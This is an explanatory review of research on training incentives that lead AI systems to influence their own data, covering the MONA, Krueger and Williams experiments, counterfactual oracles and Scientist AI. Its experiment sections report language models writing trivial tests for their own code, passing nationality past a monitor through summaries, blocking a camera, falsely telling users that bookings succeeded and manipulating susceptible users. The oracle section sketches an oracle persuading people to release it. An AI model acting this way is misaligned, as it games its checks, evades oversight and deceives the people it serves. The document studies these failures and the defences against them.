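The simplest test of the path-specific objective is a grid in which an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person stands in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them and takes the short route. Under the path-specific objective, the agent is scored as if the person were still standing there, so the short route is worth nothing and the agent goes the long way. It still takes the short route if the person ends up in the river for some other reason. A penalty for pushing would also work here, but nobody knows what the penalty for influencing political beliefs should be.

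Refitting a forecaster follows the same scheme. The run on the bank is the delicate state, and the currently published forecast is the default. The best new forecast is then the probability of a run under the current forecast, which is what refitting gives. Farquhar and colleagues warn that standard convergence results no longer apply if the default depends on the current policy. Refitting has this weakness and can alternate between two models forever.

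A system can still influence users when its training objective gives it no credit for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues tested three versions of their objective on a simulated recommender from Krueger and colleagues' hidden-incentive experiments. They treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the recommender to build loyalty by serving people well. Over 100 runs, preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, with similar accuracy. They still drifted, even when the recommender chose articles at random, because the simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that undirected side effects rarely do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability is hard to prove, and the preferences in their simulation are not stable.

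The required quantity is also hard to measure outside a simulator. Suppose a recommendation makes a user more loyal, and loyalty affects later clicks both directly and by changing the user's preferences. The objective includes only the direct effect, so computing it requires the clicks of a user who has become more loyal but has the preferences they would have had otherwise. No experiment on real people produces such a user. For effects over more than one step, designers need extra assumptions or a simulator in which they can set each variable separately.

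### Where the criterion can mislead

A missing path is strong evidence against an incentive to influence, because no world that fits the diagram can contain one. A path shows only that some world fitting the diagram has the incentive. If both of the robot's roads led to a reward of 1, the path from steering to road to reward would still be there, but switching roads would not change the reward. The diagram also leaves out the strength of the incentive, a limit Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. In the biased-coin example, influences of 0.001 and 0.39 give the same diagram, although the optimal forecast is nearly honest in the first case and 17 points too high in the second.

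A control incentive also does not always favour dishonesty. The trip-time program's best forecast is the accurate one, even though the program has a control incentive on the length of the trip. It has that incentive because its rainy-day forecast of 38 minutes would be wrong by four minutes if drivers behaved as they would after a forecast of 30.

The criterion also assumes that the learner makes the best possible decisions. It finds incentives that are present, in Krueger and colleagues' terms, but a learner may never discover or pursue them. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive and adds that an incentive outside the agent's decision problem doesn't change its behaviour. The experimental test for agents makes the same assumption, which the newspaper's monthly refitting violates. If readers' reactions changed, the accurate forecast would change and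 so would the program, just as if it were steering them. An analyst who relied on that test would draw the path from forecast to run to loss and wrongly conclude that the program benefits from its influence.

An observer can't fully settle such cases from behaviour alone. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives bounds on what an observer can infer about an AI system's decisions, even assuming that a well-specified causal model describes how the system represents the world.

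The largest source of error is probably the analyst's choice of what to draw. For the myopic heating controller, the analyst could draw one diagram per action, with that action's immediate reward as the utility. No path to the utility then passes through the next temperature. The analyst could instead draw the whole policy as one decision, with the average immediate reward as the utility. This diagram does have a path through temperature, because the policy affects which temperatures occur and the temperatures affect the rewards. Both diagrams use γ = 0. The first fits training that holds the visited states fixed, while the second fits a method like Morimura's, which adds the state part of the gradient separately.

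In other cases one diagram fits two different systems. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) gives a diagram of an agent with a built-in safety layer, then notes that the diagram models the same agent without the layer equally well. Kenton and colleagues also explain that if a diagram omits a utility, the nodes that feed into it appear to be utilities instead. A diagram of the mouse without the cheese would make reaching the right-hand square look like the mouse's goal.

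*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that Kenton and colleagues' procedure can find an agent in one version of a model and none in an essentially identical version without mechanism nodes. It also objects to the procedure's yes-or-no answer and proposes a continuous measure based on how well a supposed goal predicts the system's behaviour.

*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) offers a more systematic way to draw the diagrams. Its algorithm starts from a causal graph and a breakdown of how much value each variable contributes together with its direct effects. For every variable with a contribution of its own, it adds a value node, with arrows to that node from the variable and each of its direct effects. Two analysts who agreed on the graph and the values would draw the same diagram. They would still have to agree on which variables to include, such as whether to include the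 origin of the click model in the recommender's diagram.

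## Experiments that vary credit for consequences

A causal diagram shows whether an incentive to influence the world is possible, but not whether a training method will produce a learner that acts on it. Experiments can test this by keeping the loss or reward the same and changing only whether training credits the learner for the later effects of its outputs. Krueger and colleagues, who introduced the distinction between present and revealed incentives, built two small tests of this kind.

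The experiments test for auto-induced distributional shift, a change in the distribution of a learner's inputs caused by the learner's own outputs. A crash-prediction program trained in summer faces a distributional shift when it snows, but the shift isn't auto-induced because the program didn't cause the snow. In each test, a learner can improve its score in the intended way or by changing its later data, and it fails if it changes the data.

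### A forecast that removes later noise

The supervised test has no inputs. At each step the learner forecasts two random numbers, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so 0 is the best forecast for each. The first number always has a variance of 1. The second is exactly 0 if the learner forecast more than 0.5 for the first number at the previous step, and noisy otherwise.

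Suppose the second number has a variance of 1 when it is noisy. A learner that forecasts 0 for both numbers has an expected loss of 2 at every step. A learner that always forecasts slightly more than 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to its loss on that number but removes the noise from the second, so its total loss is about 1.25. The incentive to shift the data exists whenever the removable variance is above 0.25.

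Gradient descent doesn't find this improvement. Each update reduces the error between the forecast and that step's outcome, which on average moves the forecast back towards 0. Even a gradient that included the forecast's effect on the next step would miss the gain, because the noise jumps at 0.5 and is constant on either side.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method engineers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts the settings. Ordinary training is the inner loop, and this copying is the outer loop. Each copy includes the learner's parameters as well as its settings, so a forecast above 0.5 can spread directly.

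A learner's forecast can cross 0.5 by chance, because each update moves it towards the latest noisy outcome. The outer loop ranks learners by their loss on the last step of the interval, when a learner whose forecast crossed 0.5 one step earlier has less noise to predict. Its copies start with the same high forecast.

Learners almost never failed the test without the outer loop, but learners in large populations often failed with it, although the loss and the inner training were the same in both cases. Large populations are more likely to contain an unusual learner, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it. A team that keeps whichever version of a model scores best after a month of real use is also running an outer loop, even if the training code doesn't include one.

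### A prisoner's dilemma against the past

In the second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward at each step depends on what it does now and what it did last time.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5. With a discount factor γ above 0.5, cooperation is worthwhile. With γ = 0, the agent should always defect, and the designers want it to, because they are testing whether myopic training stays myopic. The agent can't see its previous move, so its policy is a single number, the probability of defecting.

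Krueger and colleagues trained this policy with REINFORCE and γ = 0. Raising the probability of cooperation changes the average reward at a rate of −0.5 through the immediate reward and +1 through the changed states. Myopic training uses only the action part of the gradient, the −0.5, so the agent learns to defect. Agents almost never learned to cooperate without an outer loop, but they often did when the outer loop was population-based training with large populations and short intervals.

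In one control, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that uses REINFORCE to maximise the sum of the last T rewards. Cooperation appeared only when T was more than 1. In that case, the outer loop can credit earlier cooperation for higher later rewards, even though the inner loop can't.

That explanation doesn't cover population-based training with T = 1, which also produced cooperation even though its outer loop uses only a single reward. Krueger and colleagues begin an example with five cooperating agents and no inner training, in which one agent suddenly switches to defecting. Following the same rules for a few more steps shows why defection doesn't last.

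| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Other three | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, +0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | 0 | Agent 2 becomes a defector |
| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, +0.5 | 0 | Agent 1 copies agent 2 and still defects |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | 0 | Agent 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | 0 | Agent 1 copies a cooperator again |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | 0 | Agent 2 becomes a cooperator |
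| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | 0 | Agent 2 copies a cooperator again |
| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | 0 | None needed |

A defector gains for one step, but its defection lowers its later rewards, so it soon ranks below the cooperators. The outer loop compares agents on their present rewards without adding up rewards over time, but those present rewards partly reflect what the same policies did one step earlier.

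### Cooperation without credit for the future

Q-learning fails the test in a similar way without any outer loop. With γ = 0, it keeps a running average of the immediate reward for each move and usually picks the move with the higher average. Krueger and colleagues had it choose at random 10% of the time. Neither average includes later rewards, yet the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in 3 of 5 runs, and in 10 runs of a larger set of 30 that included those five.

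The cause is a correlation between the agent's current and previous moves. If each move followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the agent would defect. But the agent tends to repeat its previous move, so most cooperative moves follow another cooperative move and earn 0, while many defections follow a defection and earn −0.5.

The effect is easy to calculate. Let x be the share of cooperative moves that follow cooperation, and y the share of defections that do. From the reward table, the two running averages are

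$$Q(\text{cooperate})=x-1,\qquad Q(\text{defect})=y-\tfrac12$$

so they are equal when x is 0.5 higher than y. In the runs that failed, both averages stayed near −0.07, which means that x was about 0.93 and y about 0.43. An agent with those shares cooperates about 86% of the time, which is within the range Krueger and colleagues observed.

The balance also corrects itself. While the agent mostly cooperates, an occasional random defection earns +0.5 and can raise the average for defecting until the agent switches to defecting. The next defection earns −0.5 and lowers that average again.

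Setting γ to 0 therefore removes the credit a move would get for its own later effects, but the average for cooperating still includes the benefit of earlier cooperation. If the agent could see its previous move, it would keep separate averages for each previous move, and the average for defecting would be 0.5 higher in both cases.

The result is fragile, though. Krueger and colleagues had to give the agent an artificial memory of having earned −0.5 by defecting after a defection, and start every run as if the previous move had been cooperative. Otherwise, the agent always learned to defect. Cooperation, once learned, persisted in runs of 50,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000, though they don't prove that it would last indefinitely. The experiment is good evidence that a zero discount factor doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but weak evidence about how often ordinary Q-learning would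 fail.

### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a fix called context swapping. It runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. If a learner improves its environment, the learner that arrives next gets the benefit.

In the example with five agents, swapping reverses the outcome. The first defector earns +0.5 and moves to a copy where the last agent cooperated, so it earns +0.5 again. The cooperator that arrives in the copy the defector left earns −1 and ranks last. The outer loop replaces that cooperator with a copy of a defector, and defection spreads until nobody cooperates.

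Swapping brought failures down to near the level of ordinary training in both unit tests. It also stopped Q-learning from settling into cooperation in every run. The exception was a population of 10 learners with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The method works when the copies don't affect each other and there are more copies than steps in an interval, so that no learner returns to a copy before the next round of selection.

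### A simulated recommender

The third environment is a rough model of a news site with ten types of users and ten types of articles. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender chooses an article to show at the top, and the user clicks on something. The recommender's loss measures only how well it predicts the click. Showing an article makes that type of user more interested in its topic. It also changes how often they return, depending on how much the article interested them.

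In each of 20 trials, Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders, each with its own copy of the site. They compared ordinary training with training in which an outer loop copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps, using the same random seeds for both. The outer loop did not change the learning rate, so it added only selection among recommenders.

With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually made up nearly the whole audience, even under ordinary training, because the designers built the side effects into the site.

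Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders with the same accuracy to separate the effect of the outer loop from that of better predictions. Recommenders with the outer loop had caused more shift above 60% accuracy, but less at low accuracy. Krueger and colleagues interpret this to mean that only fairly strong predictors can use the incentive that the outer loop reveals. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects, because a more uniform audience is easier to predict, so accuracy is partly a result of the shift. An outer loop that copies accurate recommenders may sometimes copy one that had an easier audience.

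In the recommender simulation, context swapping made no significant difference to the speed or size of the shift with the outer loop, and it mainly slowed learning without the outer loop. Krueger and colleagues suggest that as the copies of the site drift apart, the best recommendations in one are no longer the best in another. In the unit tests, every copy kept the same rules. A real company that rotated models among groups of users would be closer to the recommender simulation, since each group would remember what earlier models had shown it.

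The results held across a range of settings as long as the audience started roughly balanced and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. Neither condition comes from measurements of a real site.

### Training language models one step at a time

Krueger and colleagues started with myopic learners and added an outer loop that could reward later effects. In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues went the other way. They started with ordinary reinforcement learning and removed the credit for later rewards. To keep the agent competent, they let an overseer rate how useful each action seems for the rest of the task. The agent then maximises

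$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

where the first term is the immediate reward and the second is the overseer's approval. The overseer has to judge the action without waiting to see its consequences.

At the delivery robot's junction, an overseer who knows the roads gives steering an approval score of 1, so the robot learns to steer even though training optimizes only one step ahead. An overseer who wrongly valued the side road at 0.1, below the 0.2 for driving straight on, would teach the robot not to steer. Ordinary training would correct this mistake from experience.

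Farquhar and colleagues used this method to study multi-step reward hacking, where an early action sets up a later one so that the total reward is high but the result is bad. In their two tests with language models, both training methods used the model's own outputs, so the data depended on the learner in both. Both methods also received the same ratings. They differed only in whether reward from the second step flowed back to the first.

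#### Writing tests for one's own code

In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for a solution. A frozen copy of the model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not how well the tests covered the problem. The model being trained then wrote code and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. The test ratings counted a tenth as much as the reward for passing the tests.

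Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the tests therefore earned credit mostly for being easy to pass. After about 500 training steps, the model typically wrote one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. Later in training it went further and wrote functions that returned a constant. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the length penalty also encouraged these shortcuts, because returning the input takes fewer characters than sorting it.

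Across ten random seeds per method, ordinary training led to higher reward than MONA but produced code that did worse on high-quality hidden tests. Models tried the trick of writing easy tests under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

MONA didn't reward thorough tests, however, since ten copies of a correct test would get full marks for validity and correctness. The better tests probably came from the model's existing habits, which MONA gave it no incentive to change. The model had also trained heavily on similar problems, so Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They believe this instruction affected what the model explored and learned, in ways that are hard to determine.

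#### Loan decisions

In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A frozen monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

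The ordinarily trained model scored above that limit despite the monitor, and the MONA model scored roughly 0.4. The monitor found almost nothing to penalise in either case. To check whether nationality caused the decisions, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, so its summaries evidently conveyed nationality without stating it. The MONA model's score didn't change. The experiment used five seeds per method.

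In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty by mistake, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. The model still passed the information on without mentioning nationality. This shows that credit from the decision was enough to change what the summary contained. It doesn't show that the monitor's penalty pushed the model into hiding the information, because the model was probably reluctant to mention nationality before training began.

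To test whether the two steps worked together, Farquhar and colleagues also gave the trained model's summaries to a frozen model that had not had this training and let it decide. Early in ordinary training, the frozen model did almost as well as the trained one, so the summaries were exploiting how any such model would read them. Later, the trained model pulled ahead because it had learned to read its own summaries better than the frozen model could.

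#### Blocking a camera

In the third task, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. It earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to earn the reward only once. But if the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can put both boxes into the hole. An episode lasts at most fifty steps, so the step penalties total at most 0.5. The second box adds 1, so blocking the camera increases the total reward whenever the agent can get both boxes in.

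In the grid, Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead training looked while keeping the approval the same. With a horizon of one step, the agent delivered a single box as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. Noise in the approval made the agent worse at short horizons, but even with a lot of noise, it did well at some intermediate horizon without blocking the camera. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, although it was better at avoiding blocking the camera than an agent with very noisy approval. Designers of a real system wouldn't know the longest safe horizon, which in the grid depended on how many extra moves it took to block the camera. The safe range was wider when the agent needed two or three boxes to do so.

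MONA might work because short-sighted training keeps the agent from discovering that it can block the camera, or because the training doesn't reinforce the trick once the agent finds it. To separate these explanations, Farquhar and colleagues started training with an agent that always blocked the camera. Under MONA, the agent unlearned this in about as many steps as it takes to learn the task from scratch. Lack of exploration can't explain this result, because the agent already knew the trick.

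#### Approval that depends on outcomes

One-step training no longer kept nationality from affecting loan decisions when the approval depended on what happened next. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the rating of each loan summary with the result of a frozen model's decision based on it. Training still optimized only one step at a time, and the model being trained could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions, but it learned to write summaries that steered the frozen model's decisions.

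In this case, the credit for consequences comes through the approval rating. Each summary is rated after the decision it influenced, so its effect on that decision can change its reward within a single training step, as with the bank-run forecaster.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval equals the value of the states an expert would go on to reach, perfect one-step training does at least as well as the expert. If the expert's policy is the best possible, so is the resulting policy. They don't prove that shorter horizons are always safer, and they give an example where an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 and one looking two steps ahead earns −91. A short-sighted agent can also stumble on the first part of a trick if that part looks good immediately.

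An appendix describes a fourth environment that the main paper leaves out, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent was guaranteed to value the prize more than its rival in half of them. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, since it credits a bid with its effect on later auctions. The agents tried this and earned higher rewards, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training several agents over long episodes.

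### Training on users' ratings

In the experiments above, the language models influenced their own tests and summaries. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied influence on simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that had already had safety training, on conversations with users played by other language models. The users rated each reply from 1 to 10.

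After each round of conversations, training used the highest-rated sixteenth as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones, adjusting the model towards the first and away from the second. A simpler version that only copied the best conversations gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably. As in the gamble with selected episodes, what the model learns depends on which examples are selected.

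There were four kinds of conversation. Some users wanted encouragement to continue a harmful habit, some asked political questions, some wanted to book a ticket through a tool that always failed, and some hadn't decided whether to try something risky. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training. The model supported users' harmful plans, agreed with extreme political views, and told people their bookings had gone through when they hadn't. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became substantially more harmful, although Williams and colleagues tuned the training of those models less.

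The four differ in how much this depends on credit for later effects. Conversations about harmful habits and politics lasted one reply, so there were no later effects to credit, and myopic training would have produced the same behaviour.

In the conversations about risky choices, which lasted two replies, training did credit later effects because it scored whole conversations and labelled every reply in a highly rated one as good. Suppose the model warns a user about gambling and gets an 8, the user decides not to gamble, and the next reply gets a 5. In another conversation, the model leaves out the risks and gets a 7, the user gambles and enjoys it, and the next reply gets a 9. The second conversation has the higher average, so training reinforces its first reply, even though the warning was rated higher. In the simulation, users who took the risk had a good experience and gave higher ratings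 afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to take the risk.

Williams and colleagues don't compare this with training that scores each reply only on its own rating. Their results therefore show that influence can develop under this kind of training, but not how much of it comes from credit for the later reply. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, expecting more manipulation, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve, but they don't test that.

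The model also learned whom to influence. When only 2% of users in the conversations about harmful habits rewarded bad advice, the model gave harmful replies to them and behaved well with almost everyone else. It could tell the groups apart even in a version where they differed only in favourite colour, and it learned that difference faster than when it read that some users were gullible. When nothing at the start distinguished the groups, the model used the conversation itself, and gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with the susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

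This makes the behaviour hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no different from before training. Mixing in safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful replies, although it improved the test scores. Using another model to filter out bad conversations often helped. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to talk people out of booking.

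Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, including the booking tool that never works and the risky choices that lead to higher ratings. They argue that real users sometimes reward bad replies and that a small minority of them would be enough to produce the effect. The experiments involved no real users, so they can't show how common such users are or whether their ratings would be consistent enough for a model to learn to identify them.

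### The experiments side by side

The table compares each training method with the baseline for its task. "Later effects" means effects that arrive after the step in which the learner acted.

| Experiment | Loss or reward changed? | Data depend on the learner? | Later effects credited? | Influence pursued? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random numbers, gradient descent | Baseline | Yes | No | Almost never |
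| Two random numbers, population-based training | No | Yes | Yes, by selection | Often, in large populations |
| Dilemma, REINFORCE with γ = 0 | Baseline | Yes | No | Almost never |
| Dilemma, population-based training | No | Yes | Yes, by selection | Often, in large populations |
| Dilemma, Q-learning with γ = 0 | No | Yes | Not by design | In 10 of 30 runs, from a special start |
| Recommender, ordinary training | Baseline | Yes | No | Users change anyway |
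| Recommender, population-based training | No | Yes | Yes, by selection | More change above 60% accuracy |
| Coding and loan tasks, ordinary training | Baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coding and loan tasks, MONA | No | Yes | No | No |
| Loan task, MONA with approval based on outcomes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the approval | Yes |
| Auctions, ordinary training | Baseline | Yes | Yes | Tried, then dropped |
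| Conversations with simulated users | No comparison | Yes | In two-reply conversations | Yes |

The data depend on the learner in every row, including those where it did not learn to exert influence, so this dependence alone is again not enough to produce influence. The experiments can't show whether the dependence is necessary, because they don't compare these learners with ones that get the same credit from a fixed log.

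The evidence that credit matters is strongest in the experiments that changed only the credit, as in the unit tests and the coding and loan tasks. The auctions show that credit doesn't always lead to influence. Q-learning shows that a designer can try to remove credit but still leave some in the averages.

In all of these experiments, the designers deliberately set up the task so that influence would be rewarded. They chose a threshold of 0.5 for the random numbers, a reward table that favours cooperation over time, a nationality that always matches the right answer, and a camera that a box can block. These setups help show which training methods reveal an incentive, because a learner that does not respond to such an obvious one is probably not getting any credit for it. They do not measure how often real tasks contain incentives like these or how large they are.

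Passing a test is also limited evidence about larger systems. The forecaster in the first test has two adjustable numbers and the dilemma agent has one, so neither can represent a plan. A large language model might set up a later benefit by imitating plans in its training text, even if nothing in its current training rewards doing so. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point about MONA, which removes the training incentive for multi-step tricks but doesn't guarantee that a model won't attempt them.

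## Training rules meant to remove the incentive

Myopic training can't hide an incentive when the reward comes within a single step, as it does for the bank-run forecaster. One remedy is to score a forecast only when nobody has read it. A more ambitious one is to train a predictor on a fixed record of the past and never score it on anything its answers caused.

### Answers that nobody reads

An oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. That restriction may not make it safe, because a capable oracle could give answers that persuade people to hand it more control. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume a worst case in which at least one possible answer leads people to release the oracle, release earns the highest possible reward, and the oracle is capable enough to find that answer. An ordinary reward-maximising oracle would then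 give that answer.

Their counterfactual oracle adds a random step between the answer and its readers. In most episodes, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. In a small share of episodes, an automatic system erases the answer before anyone sees it, waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Let F be the quantity in question, o the answer, S a strictly proper score, and I_E a number that is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is

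$$R=I_E\,S(F,o)$$

The oracle can earn a reward only in erased episodes, where nobody reads its answer. No choice of o can change F in those episodes, so the strictly proper score still guarantees that the best answer is E[F | E], the average value of F when an erasure happens. An answer that would persuade people to release the oracle earns nothing, because the reward is already set to zero before anyone reads it.

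Suppose the chance of a bank run would be 20% if the newspaper published nothing, and the oracle answers 20%. Publishing that answer lowers the true chance to about 16%, by the formula for readers' reactions in the earlier example. The forecast is then about four points too high, but the program gains nothing from the difference.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. If people saw it, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. They trained a small neural network only on erased episodes, in which nobody saw the forecast, and its error fell to zero in those episodes but not in the others. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 after a forecast of 6. Over all 26 companies, a perfectly trained oracle has a mean squared error of about 19 when people read its forecasts.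 A program refitted on published outcomes would settle on a forecast of 10.5 for the same company. That forecast would come true, but it would move the profit much further from 6 than the oracle's forecast does.

The oracle's predictions are therefore accurate for a different world from the one its readers live in. Readers asking about dangers need such predictions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people act on a good warning, they prevent what it predicted. But an investor who plans to buy the company's shares would rather know about the 7.8.

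The method also has drawbacks. If the system erases one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns from only 1% of its questions, and people go without the erased answers, which they may badly need. The question must be precise enough for the automatic system to score the answer by itself. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if doctors still test the treatment after an erasure. People also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle would then do best by predicting a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, so published answers would again influence the outcome. If readers expect a forecast every morning, a missing one may alarm them, and the oracle's best answer will take that alarm into account.

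*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a design in which answers are erased only in the planning world, the model that the program uses to choose its answer. People therefore never lose an answer, but the forecast's accuracy depends on how well the program models a world without that answer, and there are no erased episodes to correct that model.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that people consider safe. This limits how the oracle can influence the world, but it can still be rewarded for that influence. An oracle that has to name the best-performing stock can still pick one that will rise because investors hear the answer. Each answer must also be rewarded separately. Suppose people consider any 5-bit message safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. If they ask two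 oracles for half of the answer each and can score only the combined answer, the oracles can together send a 10-bit message that nobody has checked for safety.

### A predictor trained on a fixed record

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI as a safer alternative to AI agents. Its central component, the Predictor, is the consequence-invariant forecaster that Bengio and colleagues described in 2026. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is developing Scientist AI.

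The Predictor takes a statement y and some context x and gives the probability that y is true. Its training target is a Bayesian posterior. Training starts from a prior P₀, which spreads probability over possible causal models of the world and favours those with shorter descriptions, and updates it on a dataset D:

$$P(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D)$$

The loss is zero only if the Predictor's answer to every query equals this posterior. Once the developers have chosen the prior and the dataset, the posterior is fixed and the Predictor's answers cannot change it, whereas the newspaper's program could change the probability it was meant to match.

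A fixed dataset can still teach a model to imitate people who have goals, so the developers relabel the text. They enter direct measurements, program outputs and proofs as facts, and everything else as a record that someone made a claim. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. The claim is false, but it is true that he wrote it. A second component, the Explainer, must then consider, as one possible explanation, that Ptolemy wrote the claim because it is true. This gives the Predictor practice at judging claims as well as reporting them. Bengio and colleagues specify what this relabelling must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it.

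No part of training may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the downstream effects of its answers. This rule covers the loss, the update rule and the choice of which saved version to keep. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then throws the game.

The rule covers the choice of saved version because selecting versions by their results in public use is an outer loop, which can reveal incentives that gradient descent leaves hidden. It also covers both predicted and real effects. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) explains that a program trained to reduce its expected future error could gain from biased forecasts that lead engineers to give it more computing power, even if it never interacts with anyone during training.

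The Predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues require it to answer questions such as "if the newspaper publishes 60%, how likely is a run?" They write this with the notation do(·), which means that someone sets a quantity from outside rather than just learning its value. Learning that the newspaper published 90% suggests that the bank was already in trouble, while setting the forecast to 90% changes only what happens afterwards. The loss measures only whether each of these conditional answers is right, regardless of which forecast the newspaper goes on to publish. During training, a stop-gradient blocks any signal from reaching the Predictor through its published answer.

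### Shuffling the future

The rule so far describes training code, but Bengio and colleagues also want a mathematical property that doesn't depend on how someone wrote the code. They define it using consequence shuffles. A consequence shuffle is a reversible map σ from possible worlds to possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event. If a fair coin will be tossed tomorrow, one shuffle swaps each world where it lands heads with the matching world where it lands tails. No shuffle can swap a rainy day with a dry one if the prior gives rain a 30% chance.

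A Predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle and every query,

$$Q(y\mid x)=Q(\sigma y\mid\sigma x)$$

A loss is invariant if Q and its shuffled version always have the same loss. A training process is invariant if it is as likely to move from one shuffled Predictor to another as it is to move between the originals.

The posterior has this property, and the proof is short. The dataset lies in the past, so a shuffle leaves it alone and σD = D. Then

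$$P(\sigma y\mid\sigma x)=\frac{P_0(\sigma y\wedge\sigma x\wedge \sigma D)}{P_0(\sigma x\wedge \sigma D)}=\frac{P_0(y\wedge x\wedge D)}{P_0(x\wedge D)}=P(y\mid x)$$

The middle step uses only the fact that a shuffle preserves prior probabilities. A loss that favours particular outcomes changes under a shuffle. Suppose two Predictors are equally accurate, but one's answers make heads more likely and the other's make tails more likely. If the first has the lower loss, swapping heads and tails gives the second the lower loss.

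Bengio and colleagues use a random walk to show what the property excludes. A token starts at position 0 on a line and moves one step left or right at a time. The probability that it moves right equals the Predictor's published forecast, as long as the forecast lies between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so the Predictor could choose its forecasts to steer the token without losing accuracy.

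One shuffle reflects the line, swapping left with right and position z with −z. An invariant Predictor's forecasts of a move to the right at z and −z must therefore add up to 100%. The table gives these forecasts for three ways of steering.

| Position | Towards +5 | Towards 0 | Towards whichever of +5 and −5 is nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| −3 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 0 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
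| +3 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| +7 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Invariant? | No | Yes | Yes |

Steering towards +5 fails because the forecasts at −3 and +3 add up to 150%. Steering towards 0 passes, as Bengio and colleagues point out, yet it is also a strong form of control. A token steered towards 0 spends about 78% of its time within one step of it, whereas an unsteered token is typically about ten steps away after a hundred moves. The symmetry rules out a preference between +5 and −5, but allows a preference for both over everywhere else.

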